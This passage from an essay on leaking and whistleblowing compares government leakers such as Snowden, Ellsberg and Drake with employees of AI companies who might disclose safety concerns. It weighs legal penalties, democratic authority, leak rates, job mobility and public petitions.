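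Aftergood (2014), in a review of *Secrets and Leaks*, doubts that leaks are as indispensable as Sagar thinks. He cites a government panel that hears appeals against classification. Between 1996 and 2012 it completely overturned the agencies' decisions in 27 percent of its cases and partly overturned another 41 percent, so officials can evidently correct one another. However, the panel only sees documents that someone already knows to ask for, so it would have been no use against a programme whose existence was secret. Shafer (2014), in *Live and Let Leak*, argues, by contrast, that Sagar exaggerates the damage leaks do and makes his conditions too strict.

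Aftergood thought that Snowden met most of Sagar's conditions, but was more troubled that he fled, which he called arguably a deeper breach of faith than the leak. On this view, someone who breaks the law for the public's sake should stand trial, as Ellsberg did. But a jury in an Espionage Act trial could not consider whether the leak had benefited the public, and Snowden has offered to return if he can argue in court that it did. Accepting punishment shows sincerity, but demanding it would be fairer if the court could hear the leaker's reasons.

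### How far the comparison with AI companies holds

The most obvious difference is in the penalties. Staff who leak commercial information usually risk their jobs and money rather than prison. Stealing trade secrets is a federal crime, but prosecutors must show that the thief meant to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and a researcher warning about a failed test has no such intent. Drake's ten felony counts are a very good guide to the researcher's risks if she works on a classified contract, but a poor one otherwise.

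The moral argument against disclosure is also weaker at a company. Sagar and Delmas both start from the idea that a leaker overrides decisions made, however indirectly, by elected people. An employee who reveals the plans of OpenAI's unelected board breaks a contract and may harm investors, but she doesn't usurp democratic authority. Sagar's point about irreversible harm still applies, because nobody can recall a published attack method or stolen model weights. Delmas's broader condition suits the typical AI case better than Sagar's, since the danger that worries safety-minded staff is often lawful. The state had inspectors general and congressional committees, flawed as they were, while many risks at an AI company have no public official responsible for them.

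The number of leaks depends partly on how many people could leak. With about four million clearance holders, 39 referrals a year come to roughly one for every 100,000 people. AIWI counted six cases at OpenAI in a single year of insiders raising concerns anonymously through journalists. Even if OpenAI had 10,000 employees, that would be about one case for every 1,700 people, roughly sixty times the rate among clearance holders. The figures are not directly comparable, because referrals include only leaks of classified information that an agency decided to pursue, and some of the OpenAI insiders may have revealed little that was secret. The gap is still wide enough to suggest that the low rate of leaks in intelligence agencies, where staff take oaths and can be imprisoned for leaking, will not carry over to technology companies.

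An NSA analyst who quits in protest has nowhere else to do the same work, but an AI safety researcher can often do similar work at a competitor or an outside evaluator. Several OpenAI staff left to found Anthropic. This mobility makes resignation a realistic alternative to leaking for researchers. It also gives AI companies a reason for secrecy that the NSA never had, because a departing researcher may take commercial ideas to a rival.

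AI staff can also speak in public. Hundreds signed a petition in September 2026 under their own names, which no group of NSA analysts could do about a classified programme. A researcher who is free to say that she is worried has less need to leak in order to be heard. But the company can still deny what she says and withhold the documents that would prove her right, which is the problem Ellsberg described.
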